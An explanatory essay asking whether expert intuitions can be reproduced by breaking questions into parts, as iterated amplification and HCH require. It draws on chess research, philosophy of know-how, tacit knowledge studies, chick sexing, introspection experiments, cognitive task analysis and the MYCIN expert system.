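# Can intuitions learned from massive experience be rebuilt by breaking questions into parts?

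## What would it mean to rebuild an intuition from questions and answers?

A strong chess player can look at an unfamiliar position and judge within seconds that White stands better. The player can name features that favour White, but did not reach the verdict by adding them up. An intuition is a judgment that a person or system makes reliably without being able to give the steps that produced it. Radiologists have intuitions about scans, translators have them about sentences, and large neural networks acquire theirs from more examples than anyone could read. Iterated amplification, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, would have people supervise such networks through question decomposition, which means answering a hard question by asking smaller questions in words and combining the answers. Whether the proposal can work depends largely on whether people who lack an intuition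 can reach the same verdicts this way.

Psychologists have tested how accurately chess players judge a position at a glance. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) showed 56 positions from professional games to 63 players for five seconds each. The weakest players were candidate masters, and eight were among the forty or so highest-rated in the world. Players rated each position on a seven-step scale, from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White, and the researchers compared their answers with a strong chess program's evaluations. World-class players missed by 1.17 steps on average and candidate masters by 1.58. A player's rating accounted for 44% of the variation in error. The judgments were still rough. The seven verdicts were equally common in the test, so always answering "equal" would have missed by about 1.71 steps on average.

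Chess manuals teach players to judge a position by king safety, material, the activity of the pieces, pawn structure, space, control of the centre, and who has the attack. Chassy and colleagues doubt that the players were running quickly through a checklist like this, because just counting the pieces at speaking speed would use up the five seconds, and because the manuals rarely explain how to weigh one criterion against another.

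Strong players also calculate. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared the games of 20 grandmasters at about three minutes a move with their games at about seven and a half seconds a move. The average loss per move, measured against the computer's choice, rose from 0.20 of a pawn in the slower games to 0.38 in the faster ones. So a good part of chess skill already consists of explicit steps, and the quick judgment is the part that is hard to rebuild.

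### A small tree of questions

Imagine a group of people who know the rules and have read a manual, but who have no feel for the game. One of them receives the question about the position and passes parts of it to the others. For an invented position, the exchange might run like this:

- **Root question:** Which side stands better, and by how much?
  - **Who has more material?** Neither side. Each has a queen, two rooks, six pawns and one minor piece (a knight or a bishop).
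  - **Whose king is safer?** White's. The person who gave this answer first asked two questions of their own:
    - **How many pawns shelter each king?** Three shelter White's and one shelters Black's.
    - **Can White's queen and rooks reach the open lines beside the black king?** Yes, within two moves.
  - **Whose minor piece does more?** White's. The knight holds a central square from which no pawn can drive it, and Black's bishop sits behind its own pawns.
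- **Answer at the root:** White has a clear advantage.

A careful beginner could manage every line except the last. The three answers don't establish whether White's advantage is small, clear or decisive, so the person at the root has to weigh them without a master's experience. They could ask a further question, such as how much an exposed king matters when material is level, or have the others play the position forward and see what happens.

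Calculating moves ahead often helps in judging a position. In a worked example in *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), White has a small edge according to a list of named criteria, and calculation then shows that the edge is significant because it reaches positions that anyone can judge. But calculation frequently stops short of checkmate or a large gain of material, and then someone has to judge the final positions by the same criteria as before. In some endgames and attacks, however, principles alone do not identify the best move and the player must calculate, according to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

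### Amplification and distillation

A tree like this is far too slow to consult for every question, so iterated amplification uses it to produce training data. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call the human H and the model in training X. H receives a question, asks X a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before asking the next, and then writes a final answer. H and several copies of X together form the amplified system, and creating this system is called amplification. In the next step, distillation, X learns to predict the amplified system's answer directly from the question, without subquestions. The improved X then assists H, and the cycle repeats.

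At first X answers at random, so it learns only what H can answer without help. Once X can answer those simple questions, H can use its answers to work out slightly harder ones. A second model learns to imitate how H asks sub-questions and combines the answers, and it generates most of the data so that H doesn't have to. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) gives the condition for progress as a > d, where a is the ability that amplification adds in each round and d is the ability that distillation loses.

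Christiano and colleagues tried the cycle on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model sees a rule that sends each of 64 items to another place, and must find where an item lands after many applications of the rule. The decomposition is exact. To find where an item lands after 40 applications, ask where it lands after 20, then ask where an item starting from that place lands after 20 more:

σ⁴⁰(x) = σ²⁰(σ²⁰(x))

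The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. They needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. These results are good evidence that the training loop is stable, but they are no evidence about the intuitions of chess masters or translators, because a short program took the human's place and every puzzle came with a known rule for combining answers. As the paper acknowledges, its experiments do not test whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

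The best-known relative of the scheme is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* describes how a fast network proposes moves, a search of 1,600 steps improves on them (amplification), and the network then learns to predict what the search will choose (distillation). Because Go has a winner, the program can also check its judgments against results. Iterated amplification is for tasks that have no such score, where the only standard for a good answer comes from how the human splits questions and combines the replies.

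### HCH and its two settings

If the cycle ran forever and every distillation were perfect, the result would be HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) defines it through Hugh, a man who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without limit.

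Nobody could build HCH, but it sets the target. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that amplification based purely on imitation approaches HCH as data, model size and training time grow without bound. If HCH would get a question wrong, training a model to imitate it does not push the model toward the right answer.

Each copy of Hugh must ask smaller questions than the one it received. The commenter Vaniver observed under Christiano's post that if Hugh forwards each question unchanged, the tower of copies is infinite and no copy does any work. Rafael Harth pointed out in another comment that HCH is a family of schemes that vary by which human fills the tree and how long each copy may think.

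These settings matter a great deal for intuition. If every box contains a grandmaster, the tree will judge chess positions well, but only because the grandmasters already had the intuition. A novice given twenty years and some opponents may simply become an expert. The hard case is an ordinary person with an hour or a day, because nobody in the tree accumulates the experience that produced the skill.

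Adding people does not change that. Under the same post, the commenter cousin_it proposed a tree with ten levels, in which each person could ask ten questions and think for one day. That adds up to about 1.1 billion days of thinking, or three million years, but no member has more than a day's practice at anything. Christiano guessed that the tree could start without calculus and work out general relativity, provided members could send each other pointers to earlier work, but he added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

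Letting workers share notes might help. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, Alex Zhu distinguishes weak HCH, where people only pass questions down and answers up, from strong HCH, where they can also talk directly and write to a shared memory. Knowledge can then accumulate there even though each worker leaves after a day. But a note helps only if someone managed to write the knowledge down and the next reader can absorb it in the time allowed.

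### Three standards of success

Arguments about whether a tree of questions and answers can "match" an intuition often mix up three demands: accuracy, competitiveness and explanation. Accuracy requires the tree to give the same answers as the learned skill. Competitiveness, in this debate, requires it to perform as well as a system trained without the method, using similar resources. Explanation, the most ambitious demand, also requires it to show what knowledge the skill contains and why anyone should trust its answers.

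A method can meet one of these and fail the others. People who searched every line of a chess game to its end would judge each position perfectly, but the search would take far too long to finish. A chess manual gives sound reasons, but its verdicts are weaker than a master's. A large enough crowd could reproduce a neural network's answers exactly by doing its arithmetic by hand, without anyone in the crowd learning anything about chess. Christiano has proposed ascription universality to rule out cases like the last one. It roughly requires the tree to be better informed than any beliefs one could reasonably attribute to the computation.

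Distillation makes the explanation standard harder to meet. Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to discard the tree of questions and perhaps to learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage, since solving the pieces separately can be very inefficient. But a model that treats a problem as a whole, and cannot produce an explanation of how it does so, has an intuition of its own. The tree's written reasoning explains the answers the model was trained on, but not how the model answers a new question.

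Christiano's agenda includes a partial answer. Zhu describes further training in which the model must also answer questions about its reasons, while the overseer (the person, or the tree of people and models, whose judgments train it) audits a random sample in great depth. The FAQ lists producing understandable descriptions of arbitrary cognition as a major open problem.

Hubinger distinguishes training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A training method is competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness depends on whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. The finished model is an ordinary network, so running it need not cost more than running any other network of its size. The extra expense comes during training, when people and models must produce and check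 the decompositions. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), which describes a method for improving such question trees by hand, lists cheaper decompositions among the work still to do.

Hubinger thinks the scheme could perform poorly on tasks that need intuition. If trees of people cannot reproduce "intuitive flashes of insight", and the important tasks need them, imitating HCH will yield a weaker product. Failure at a single skill would not be fatal. For example, Hubinger expects imitation to do poorly at fine motor control, but thinks this would matter little if the main economic uses of AI are in reasoning and decision-making.

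### Why a shortfall would matter

Current AI systems get their skill largely from sources other than a human tree. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training on public information from the internet, other datasets and text generated by other models, then further training to shape the models' behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as the product of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data. Such data suits outcome-based training, which rewards the final result and leaves the steps to the model, because a grader can check an answer or a proof without knowing how the model found it.

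If a human tree cannot match the skill that this training produces, its designers can either accept a weaker AI that the tree can supervise or use the stronger system and trust judgments that the tree cannot follow. The weaker AI might still be worth having. In a comment on the 2020 overview of his agenda, Christiano allows that aligned systems could help people in important ways even if they do not fully use the available data and computation. But he also wants safe methods to be competitive, because developers under pressure from rivals will be tempted by whatever works better.

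Zhu's FAQ takes up the objection that some tasks are too intuitive to split. It suggests search for Go and questions about visible features for images. Translation is harder because fluent speakers have so little explicit knowledge of how they do it. Zhu reports Christiano as saying that people translating this way will probably have to rely at some point on the bare statistical fact that X commonly leads to Y. Someone at the bottom of the tree of questions could apply such a rule and answer correctly, but they would first have to get the rule from somewhere, and their only justification for it would be that it has held before.

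## What do experts know that they cannot say?

*Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946) uses chess to argue against intellectualism, the view that thought makes an action intelligent because a person considers some rule or truth and then applies it. According to Gilbert Ryle, most philosophers at the time held this view. In his example, a clever player tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them and can recite them on demand, but he may still play badly, because the right maxim doesn't come to mind when he needs it or because he can't see how to apply it.

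The regress argument generalises the example. Suppose doing anything intelligently requires a person to consider a rule first. People can consider rules badly, for instance by picking one that has nothing to do with the situation. So considering a rule intelligently would require first considering another rule about which rules to consider, and so on without end, and nobody could ever begin. Hertzberg's *Acting Automatically* (2023) makes the same point with an instruction manual, which readers can follow only if they already know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver.

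Ryle takes another version from Lewis Carroll. A pupil accepts the premises of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the premise that if the others are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts that too and still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. More premises of this kind won't help, because the pupil has all the facts but lacks the ability to infer some of them from others.

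The person at the root of the chess tree has the same difficulty. Even if they had a rule for weighing the answers to the subquestions, they would have to judge whether it suits this position. In any tree of questions, someone eventually has to answer without asking another question.

Defenders of intellectualism reply that people often use knowledge without considering it first. In the philosopher Carl Ginet's example, someone leaving a room turns the doorknob automatically, acting on the knowledge that this opens the door. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, Ginet concluded that the regress refutes only the idea that people must contemplate knowledge before acting on it. Julia Tanney objects, in the same encyclopedia's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, that if a hidden mechanism applies the rules, nobody has explained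 why it applies them correctly. The dispute makes little difference to a question tree, since both sides accept that people can act well without consulting instructions.

Ryle says that experts "cannot tell us what they know", but also that one can always state the reasons for their success "in principle, if not in practice". Both can be true if a correct description of a skill can still fail to make its reader skilful. That leaves some hope for breaking questions into parts, because whoever answers the parts only has to follow the description one step at a time, without becoming a good chess player.

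### Tacit knowledge and the stages of skill

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, called such abilities tacit knowledge and summed them up in the remark that we know more than we can tell. People recognise a familiar face among thousands and usually can't say how. Cyclists keep their balance by steering into a fall, and Polanyi worked out the rule they follow. For a rider leaning at angle θ and moving at speed v, the radius of the turn must be about

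r = v² / (g tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright, because nobody can do the sum in time. But the formula is short and anyone with a calculator can use it. Polanyi's example therefore shows that riders cannot state their skill, and also that someone else can state a good part of it.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought that experts stop using rules altogether. They described five stages of learning. A novice driver changes gear at a fixed speed, and an advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver chooses a goal and uses it to decide which details matter. A proficient driver sees at once what matters but still has to work out what to do, and an expert also sees at once what to do. *Skill* (Stanley and Williamson, 2017) quotes Hubert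 Dreyfus as saying that to suppose an expert's rules have become unconscious is like supposing that a cyclist's training wheels have become invisible.

If Dreyfus is right, experts asked for their rules may well recite ones they gave up years ago. That would be a serious problem for anyone hoping to fill a question tree by interviewing them. But Dreyfus's claim is about how experts think, and a different procedure might still reach the same verdicts.

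### Would it help if know-how were knowledge of facts?

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defend a modern form of intellectualism. According to *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (Bzdak, 2008), they hold that Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and knows this "under a practical mode of presentation". They add the last condition because someone can know such a fact without knowing how to do the activity. For example, a swimming instructor can point to a swimmer and truthfully tell a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil then knows a fact about how to swim but may still not know how to swim.

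Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that the clause does not solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Glick's example of a skilled swimmer who forgets how to swim and then watches a recording of herself swimming the day before. She learns from it how she is able to swim, but she would still sink if she tried.

Stanley and Williamson later described skill as a disposition to know the relevant facts when the time comes to act. A trained detective knows whether the suspect is lying, and a skilled cook knows whether the soup is ready. A good basketball player knows that this defender is likely to fall for a feint now. They say Dreyfus wrongly assumed that all reasons must be general rules, when an expert's reasons usually concern one situation.

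Facts like "The soup is ready" and "White has a clear advantage" are easy to write down, but a novice who reads one learns only the verdict on one pot of soup or one position. The skill lies in reaching such verdicts in new cases, and Stanley and Williamson accept that there may be no finite way of describing it without words like "this" and "now". The blog post *Stanley on Cognitive Neuroscience* (2012) cites Stanley's example of a boxer who can only demonstrate and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." A message in a question tree could include a film of the boxer, but its reader would still have to notice what matters in it. So even if intellectualism is true, it doesn't give the tree's designers a written description of the skill to work from.

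### Four reasons why knowledge goes unsaid

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thinks that Polanyi made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is" (quoted in Kiesling, *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*). Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides it into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, as the rules of a language do. For a question tree, it helps to regroup tacit knowledge by what prevents people from writing it down.

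**Some expert knowledge goes unsaid because nobody has asked for it.** Physicists measure the quality of a small sapphire cylinder by how long it rings after being set vibrating. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that a group at Moscow State University measured very long ringing times that no Western laboratory matched for about twenty years, until the summer of 1999. Collins attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge. Part of the skill is finding a support that absorbs no energy from the crystal. Experts often leave out such details because they don't realise that a newcomer needs them. People working through a tree of questions can still get this kind of knowledge if they can ask an expert, but novices without access to one may never discover what to ask.

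**Other people can observe some of what experts can't observe in themselves.** A cricket ball may reach the batsman at up to 160 km per hour, so the batsman has to start judging its path before the bowler lets go. According to research that Stanley and Williamson cite, advanced players use the motion of the bowler's arm and hand, mainly between the landing of the front foot and the release of the ball. A player could rely on this cue without being able to name it. Now that researchers have identified it, a group of people could go through a film of the bowler and ask about the arm in each frame. Collins (2001) calls this unrecognised knowledge, and notes that once scientists recognise it they can pass it on without personal contact. Such knowledge therefore prevents people from breaking a question into parts only until somebody has done the research.

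**Stating it would take too long.** A storekeeper may be able to find any of 50,000 parts in a warehouse but need months to dictate where they all are. No one could memorise the list, but a tree could use it easily because each question needs only one line. The difficulty arises when every judgment depends on most of the list at once. If a verdict rested on a million weak clues, and each took a second to read and add up, one person working eight hours a day would need about 35 days to reach it. A thousand people could share the clues and finish in about 17 minutes, but they would have to start again for the next question. Collins's relational kind includes both this case and the sapphire, since the description might take a sentence or fill a library. That difference in length matters greatly for a tree, and skills learned from millions of examples could well need the longer kind of description.

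**No statement would be enough.** Carroll's pupil lacked the ability to follow a simple inference, which no further sentence could supply. That blocks a tree only if its members lack the ability too, and ordinary adults have it. Collective knowledge is similar. According to Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Collins locates it in society, whose members' brains connect somewhat as neurons do within one brain. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact, not that any knowledge belongs to the group. On either account, people who grew up speaking a language can usually tell whether a remark in it is rude, so a tree that includes such a speaker can ask them. If none of its members knows the community, written rules of etiquette may not be enough. Collins notes that scientists also pass on knowledge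 through contact with one another, though none of them can put it into words, and people who exchange only written messages lose most of that contact.

### Harth's argument from cognitive primitives

Rafael Harth argues more generally that decomposition will struggle with expertise. He starts with the usual definition of "intuition", knowledge acquired without conscious reasoning, which he considers too broad. Someone who hears "5 × 8" thinks of 40 without noticing any calculation, and someone who catches a ball doesn't notice working out where it will land, but neither would claim to have used intuition. A mathematician may feel at once that a conjecture is true and find a short proof two minutes later. The proof can't have caused the feeling, but from then on the mathematician cites the proof instead of intuition. Harth concludes that people speak of intuition when they cannot explain a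 result afterwards, however they reached it.

Catching a ball doesn't fit this account well, because few people could explain how they do it. Harth answers that it doesn't seem impressive enough to need explaining, and that anyone who studied what the brain has to do to catch a ball might start calling it intuition.

Harth thinks intuition is not a special mode of thought, because the mind hides most of its steps all the time. People notice an answer such as 40 but not the process that produced it. Harth uses the AI researcher Alex Turner's term "primitive" for a step that the mind performs at once and that people cannot observe the workings of. Many programmers have a primitive for 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Other people have to double repeatedly from 2, and may have to split the last doubling into 500 + 500, 12 + 12 and 1,000 + 24. A chess master has primitives that turn an arrangement of pieces into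 an estimate of who stands better, and the mathematician Ramanujan evidently had some that most people could not replace with a month of work.

People who split a question into parts still rely on primitives that they can't split. In HCH, each person who receives answers from below must still use them to solve the original problem in their own head. According to Harth, the tree can either help its members form new primitives or manage with the ones they have. New primitives usually come from talent and long experience, and Harth thinks a tree can't provide anything near the popular figure of 10,000 hours. Experts would bring a good stock of primitives but couldn't add much to it, and where a neural network makes better judgments than any human, no expert has the primitives to match it.

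Managing with existing primitives is less restrictive than it sounds, because a tree has to reach the expert's answer but can take different steps to get there. The person who doubles repeatedly gets the same answer as the programmer without the programmer's primitive. Harth's own account of intuition supports this reply. If the mathematician can drop the hunch once a proof exists, a tree that finds the proof doesn't need the hunch. But the tree might need far more time, because the mathematician used the hunch to choose which conjecture to try to prove.

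According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carlotta Pavese compares a practical grasp of a task to a computer program that breaks the task into the smallest operations the system can already carry out. By that standard, instructions that are complete for one reader may be useless to another. Most adults can follow "Double 512", the last step in calculating 2¹⁰ by repeated doubling, but a small child can't. Arithmetic is an easy case, though, because people can work out the smaller steps from the definition of 2¹⁰. The only comparable definition anyone has of "White stands better" in chess requires playing out every possible continuation.

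An expert can sometimes supply the missing steps. Chudnoff's *In Search of Intuition* describes a novice who thinks two physics problems are alike because both involve a slope. An expert sees that one calls for Newton's laws and the other for the conservation of energy. Chudnoff expects the problems to seem different to the novice too once the expert points out the relevant features, because the novice could already think about energy and only needed someone to suggest it. This is a plausible assumption, not an experimental result.

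Chudnoff thinks perception is different. A birdwatcher can draw a beginner's attention to an American robin's orange breast, its slightly darker head, the white spots around its eyes and the white patch on its lower belly. The beginner will agree that the bird is a robin, but it won't look like a robin to them until they have seen many more. Their agreement is enough for a tree that only has to give the right answer. The beginner identified the bird without the expert's primitive, but only because the birdwatcher knew which features to point out.

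## How much expert skill has been put into words when researchers tried?

Hatcheries want to separate male chicks from females within hours of hatching, when the visible difference is a bump about the size of a pinhead. Professional chick sexers sort about 1,000 birds an hour with more than 98% accuracy, looking at each bump for about half a second. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that in many cases they say they have no idea how they decide. Their work is a good test of whether someone can point out the deciding features to a novice, as Chudnoff's birdwatcher did.

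Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. Biederman, a vision psychologist, had looked at a published set of pictures on and off for almost two decades without seeing what separated the sexes. Carlson circled the place to look in each picture. The two researchers then worked out for themselves that the bump there is convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference.

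They then gave 18 of these pictures to students and university staff who knew nothing about chicks. One group scored 60.5%, spent about a minute reading instructions on where to look and what shape to look for, and scored 84% on a second attempt. Another group got no instructions and fell from 59% to 54%. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72% on the same pictures. The instructed novices also tended to misjudge the same pictures as the professionals.

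The novices had not become better chick sexers than the professionals. The pictures came from a collection of rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live bird can squeeze the bump and watch it change shape. The last few per cent of accuracy also take much longer to learn. Sexers estimated they had needed about two and a half months to reach 95% and between two and six years to reach their best, with much of the later time spent on rare types. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates, a sexer who was right 95% of the time would have lost eight dollars on every thousand chicks.

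So one question, "Is the bump rounded?", is enough to classify most birds, and any adult can answer it. Carlson knew where to look but didn't put the question into words. Two outsiders did that by working out what he was seeing.

### Asking people for their reasons

Many people can't identify what influenced their own judgments. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when giving reasons, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it.

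They also describe a puzzle from 1931 in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. The hard solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, the experimenter casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint afterwards, even under persistent questioning. Some had also seen the experimenter twirl a weight on a cord, which other trials had shown to be no help. All of them credited the twirling for their solution.

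Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgments by picking a plausible cause, much as a stranger would. In one experiment, participants read a portfolio about a woman, rated her, and said how each of several facts had affected their ratings. Observers who had not read the portfolio guessed what effect such facts would have. For ratings of her intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked her, the readers' reports correlated −0.31, and the observers did about as badly.

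Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. Newer experiments have had more encouraging results. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or between films that varied on nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. Reported and estimated weights had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices described that person's weights less accurately than the person did. In Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, people's reports of how much 11 known biases had influenced them had correlations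 of between 0.3 and 0.45 with the measured influence.

People therefore have some insight into their own choices. But about half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, and they were following their own preferences. A translator or a doctor has to get something right, often by combining many cues.

### When verbal reports are reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can report what they are paying attention to if they do so at the time or very soon afterwards. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can mention 315 and 765 along the way, because they have to hold those numbers in mind. But they can't describe how they recognised the figure 7 or remembered that 3 plus 4 makes 7. Recognition may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds, and its intermediate stages never enter short-term memory. If an experimenter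 asks about something a person never attended to, the person can only infer an answer. On this view, most of Nisbett and Wilson's participants were answering such questions.

Reports made at the right time can be very accurate. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated their rule on every trial and then placed the card. They put it where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

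People report less about how they do a task as they practise it more. In another experiment, people learned pairs of syllables more easily if they had already learned a third item that linked the two. Most of them mentioned at least one such link afterwards. A group that practised for ten extra rounds mentioned fewer links, apparently because they now recalled one syllable directly from the other.

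An expert who thinks aloud about a particular case will therefore give a mostly trustworthy account of the steps they still take deliberately, but will leave out steps that practice has merged into one of Harth's primitives. A learner who still has to think about those missing steps could be the best person to describe some of them.

### Skill that runs ahead of its description

In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, Berry and Broadbent (1984) tested whether people could describe a skill they had just learned. In one task, participants ran a simulated sugar factory, trying to keep output on target by choosing how many workers to employ each time. Practice made them better at control but no better at answering questions about the system. Teaching them about the system improved their answers but not their control, unless they also talked aloud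 as they worked. Dienes and Berry (1997) report in *Implicit learning* that many could not say how they did it and protested that they were "unable to put it into words".

The factory has a very short description, which Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) give in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*. If W is the number of workers in hundreds and P the output in thousands of tons, then

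Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁

with output limited to between 1 and 12, and a random shift of one unit on about two-thirds of turns. Suppose the factory has just made 5,000 tons and the target is 9,000. The manager should employ (9 + 5) / 2 = 7 hundred workers. Anyone with this formula could manage the factory as well as the random shifts allow, but participants improved without finding it.

Later experiments that Dienes and Berry review suggest that participants had instead remembered particular situations and what had worked in them. In one experiment, participants did best in situations they had already handled successfully and performed at chance in new ones. The factory has only 144 combinations of output and workforce (12 × 12), so although the participants' intuition was hard to state as a rule, it would have been easy to write down as a table that a clerk could use to do the same job.

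Buchner and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the best managers had sometimes given the worst answers about the factory. Good managers keep the factory near its target, so they see fewer of the 144 combinations the questionnaire covers. Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, also concludes that there is little evidence that what people can do in this task differs greatly from what they can report.

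People still improved at the task before they could pass on what they had learned. In a study that Dienes and Berry describe, participants wrote instructions for someone else after every ten turns. The instructions did not help readers until about 40 turns after the writers' own performance had improved.

Arthur Reber's experiments on artificial grammars had similar results. Participants memorised strings of letters that followed hidden rules about order, and then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a later version, participants classified 63% of strings correctly and then described their rules as fully as they could. Researchers who applied the stated rules mechanically classified only 53% correctly, so the descriptions captured less than a quarter of the participants' advantage over guessing.

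In another group's study, participants marked the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and these marks fully accounted for how well they classified the strings. They could point to the evidence in a particular case, even though people who tried to state general rules left out most of what they knew. Carlson had done much the same when he circled the bumps. A question tree works on particular cases, so it could use this ability as long as one of its members has the skill and can point to the evidence.

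Putting something into words can also interfere with a judgment. *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1990 experiment in which people watched a video of a bank robbery. Those who then described the robber were 25% worse at picking him out of a line-up than those who listed American states and their capitals. Thirty-one laboratories repeated the experiment. According to *Verbal overshadowing* by Zwaan (2014), whose laboratory took part, an error in the instructions put two of the tasks in the wrong order, so the laboratories ran a second set of experiments with the order corrected. Alogna and colleagues found that describing the robber straight after the video made people 4% less likely to choose him, and describing him 20 minutes later made them 16% less likely.

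The effect is real, but it is smaller than the first report suggested and depends heavily on timing. It also concerns memory for a face seen once. A tree can avoid much of the problem by passing on the picture along with any description.

### Interviewing experts about particular cases

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for drawing out knowledge that experts don't volunteer. Interviewers typically take an expert through one difficult incident several times, asking what they noticed, what they expected to happen and what a beginner would have missed.

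In *Critical decision method* (1993), Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used this method to study nurses in newborn intensive care units. Experienced nurses could sometimes tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they could not explain how. When the researchers asked about specific babies, the nurses described many cues, including some missing from the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. However, a list of cues does not show how to weigh them when they conflict.

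A common estimate is that experts leave out about 70% of what a learner needs. One source is *The use of cognitive task analysis to improve instructional descriptions of procedures* (2012), by Clark, Pugh and colleagues. Trauma surgeons described how to insert a temporary shunt into a damaged artery in the thigh. Those who spoke from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions in a description drawn from a structured interview with another surgeon. Only ten surgeons took part, so the exact figure means little. It also excludes knowledge that nobody managed to state, because researchers can only count a step as omitted if somebody else has listed it.

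Better descriptions do improve teaching. Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013), in *Cognitive Task Analysis-Based Training*, pooled studies that compared training based on these methods with other training, and found an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee with the better material would outscore about 81% of those given other training. But trainees usually practise as well as read. The descriptions may help partly by showing them what to practise, which would not benefit members of a tree who never practise.

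### Expert systems

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers tried to write expert knowledge as explicit rules that computers could run. MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, held several hundred rules about serious bacterial infections, obtained largely from specialists. It worked much like a tree of questions. To recommend a drug, it first had to identify the likely bacteria, so it searched for rules about their identity. Each rule raised further questions, and when no rule could answer one, MYCIN prompted the doctor for the answer.

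One rule concluded, with a strength of 0.6, that an organism was probably *Bacteroides* if it was rod-shaped, stained Gram-negative (a standard laboratory test) and grew without oxygen. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths a and b, MYCIN combined them as

a + b(1 − a)

so that strengths of 0.6 and 0.4 gave 0.76. The formula supplies what the person at the root of the chess tree lacked, a fixed way of weighing the answers. It works less well when two rules rest on much the same evidence, because it counts that evidence twice.

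MYCIN, a program built from a few hundred written rules, did well in a blind test. In *Antimicrobial selection by a computer* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues asked eight specialists to judge treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. The judges found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five specialists on Stanford's faculty. So written rules could match good doctors in a narrow field, provided that a person examined the patient and typed in the findings.

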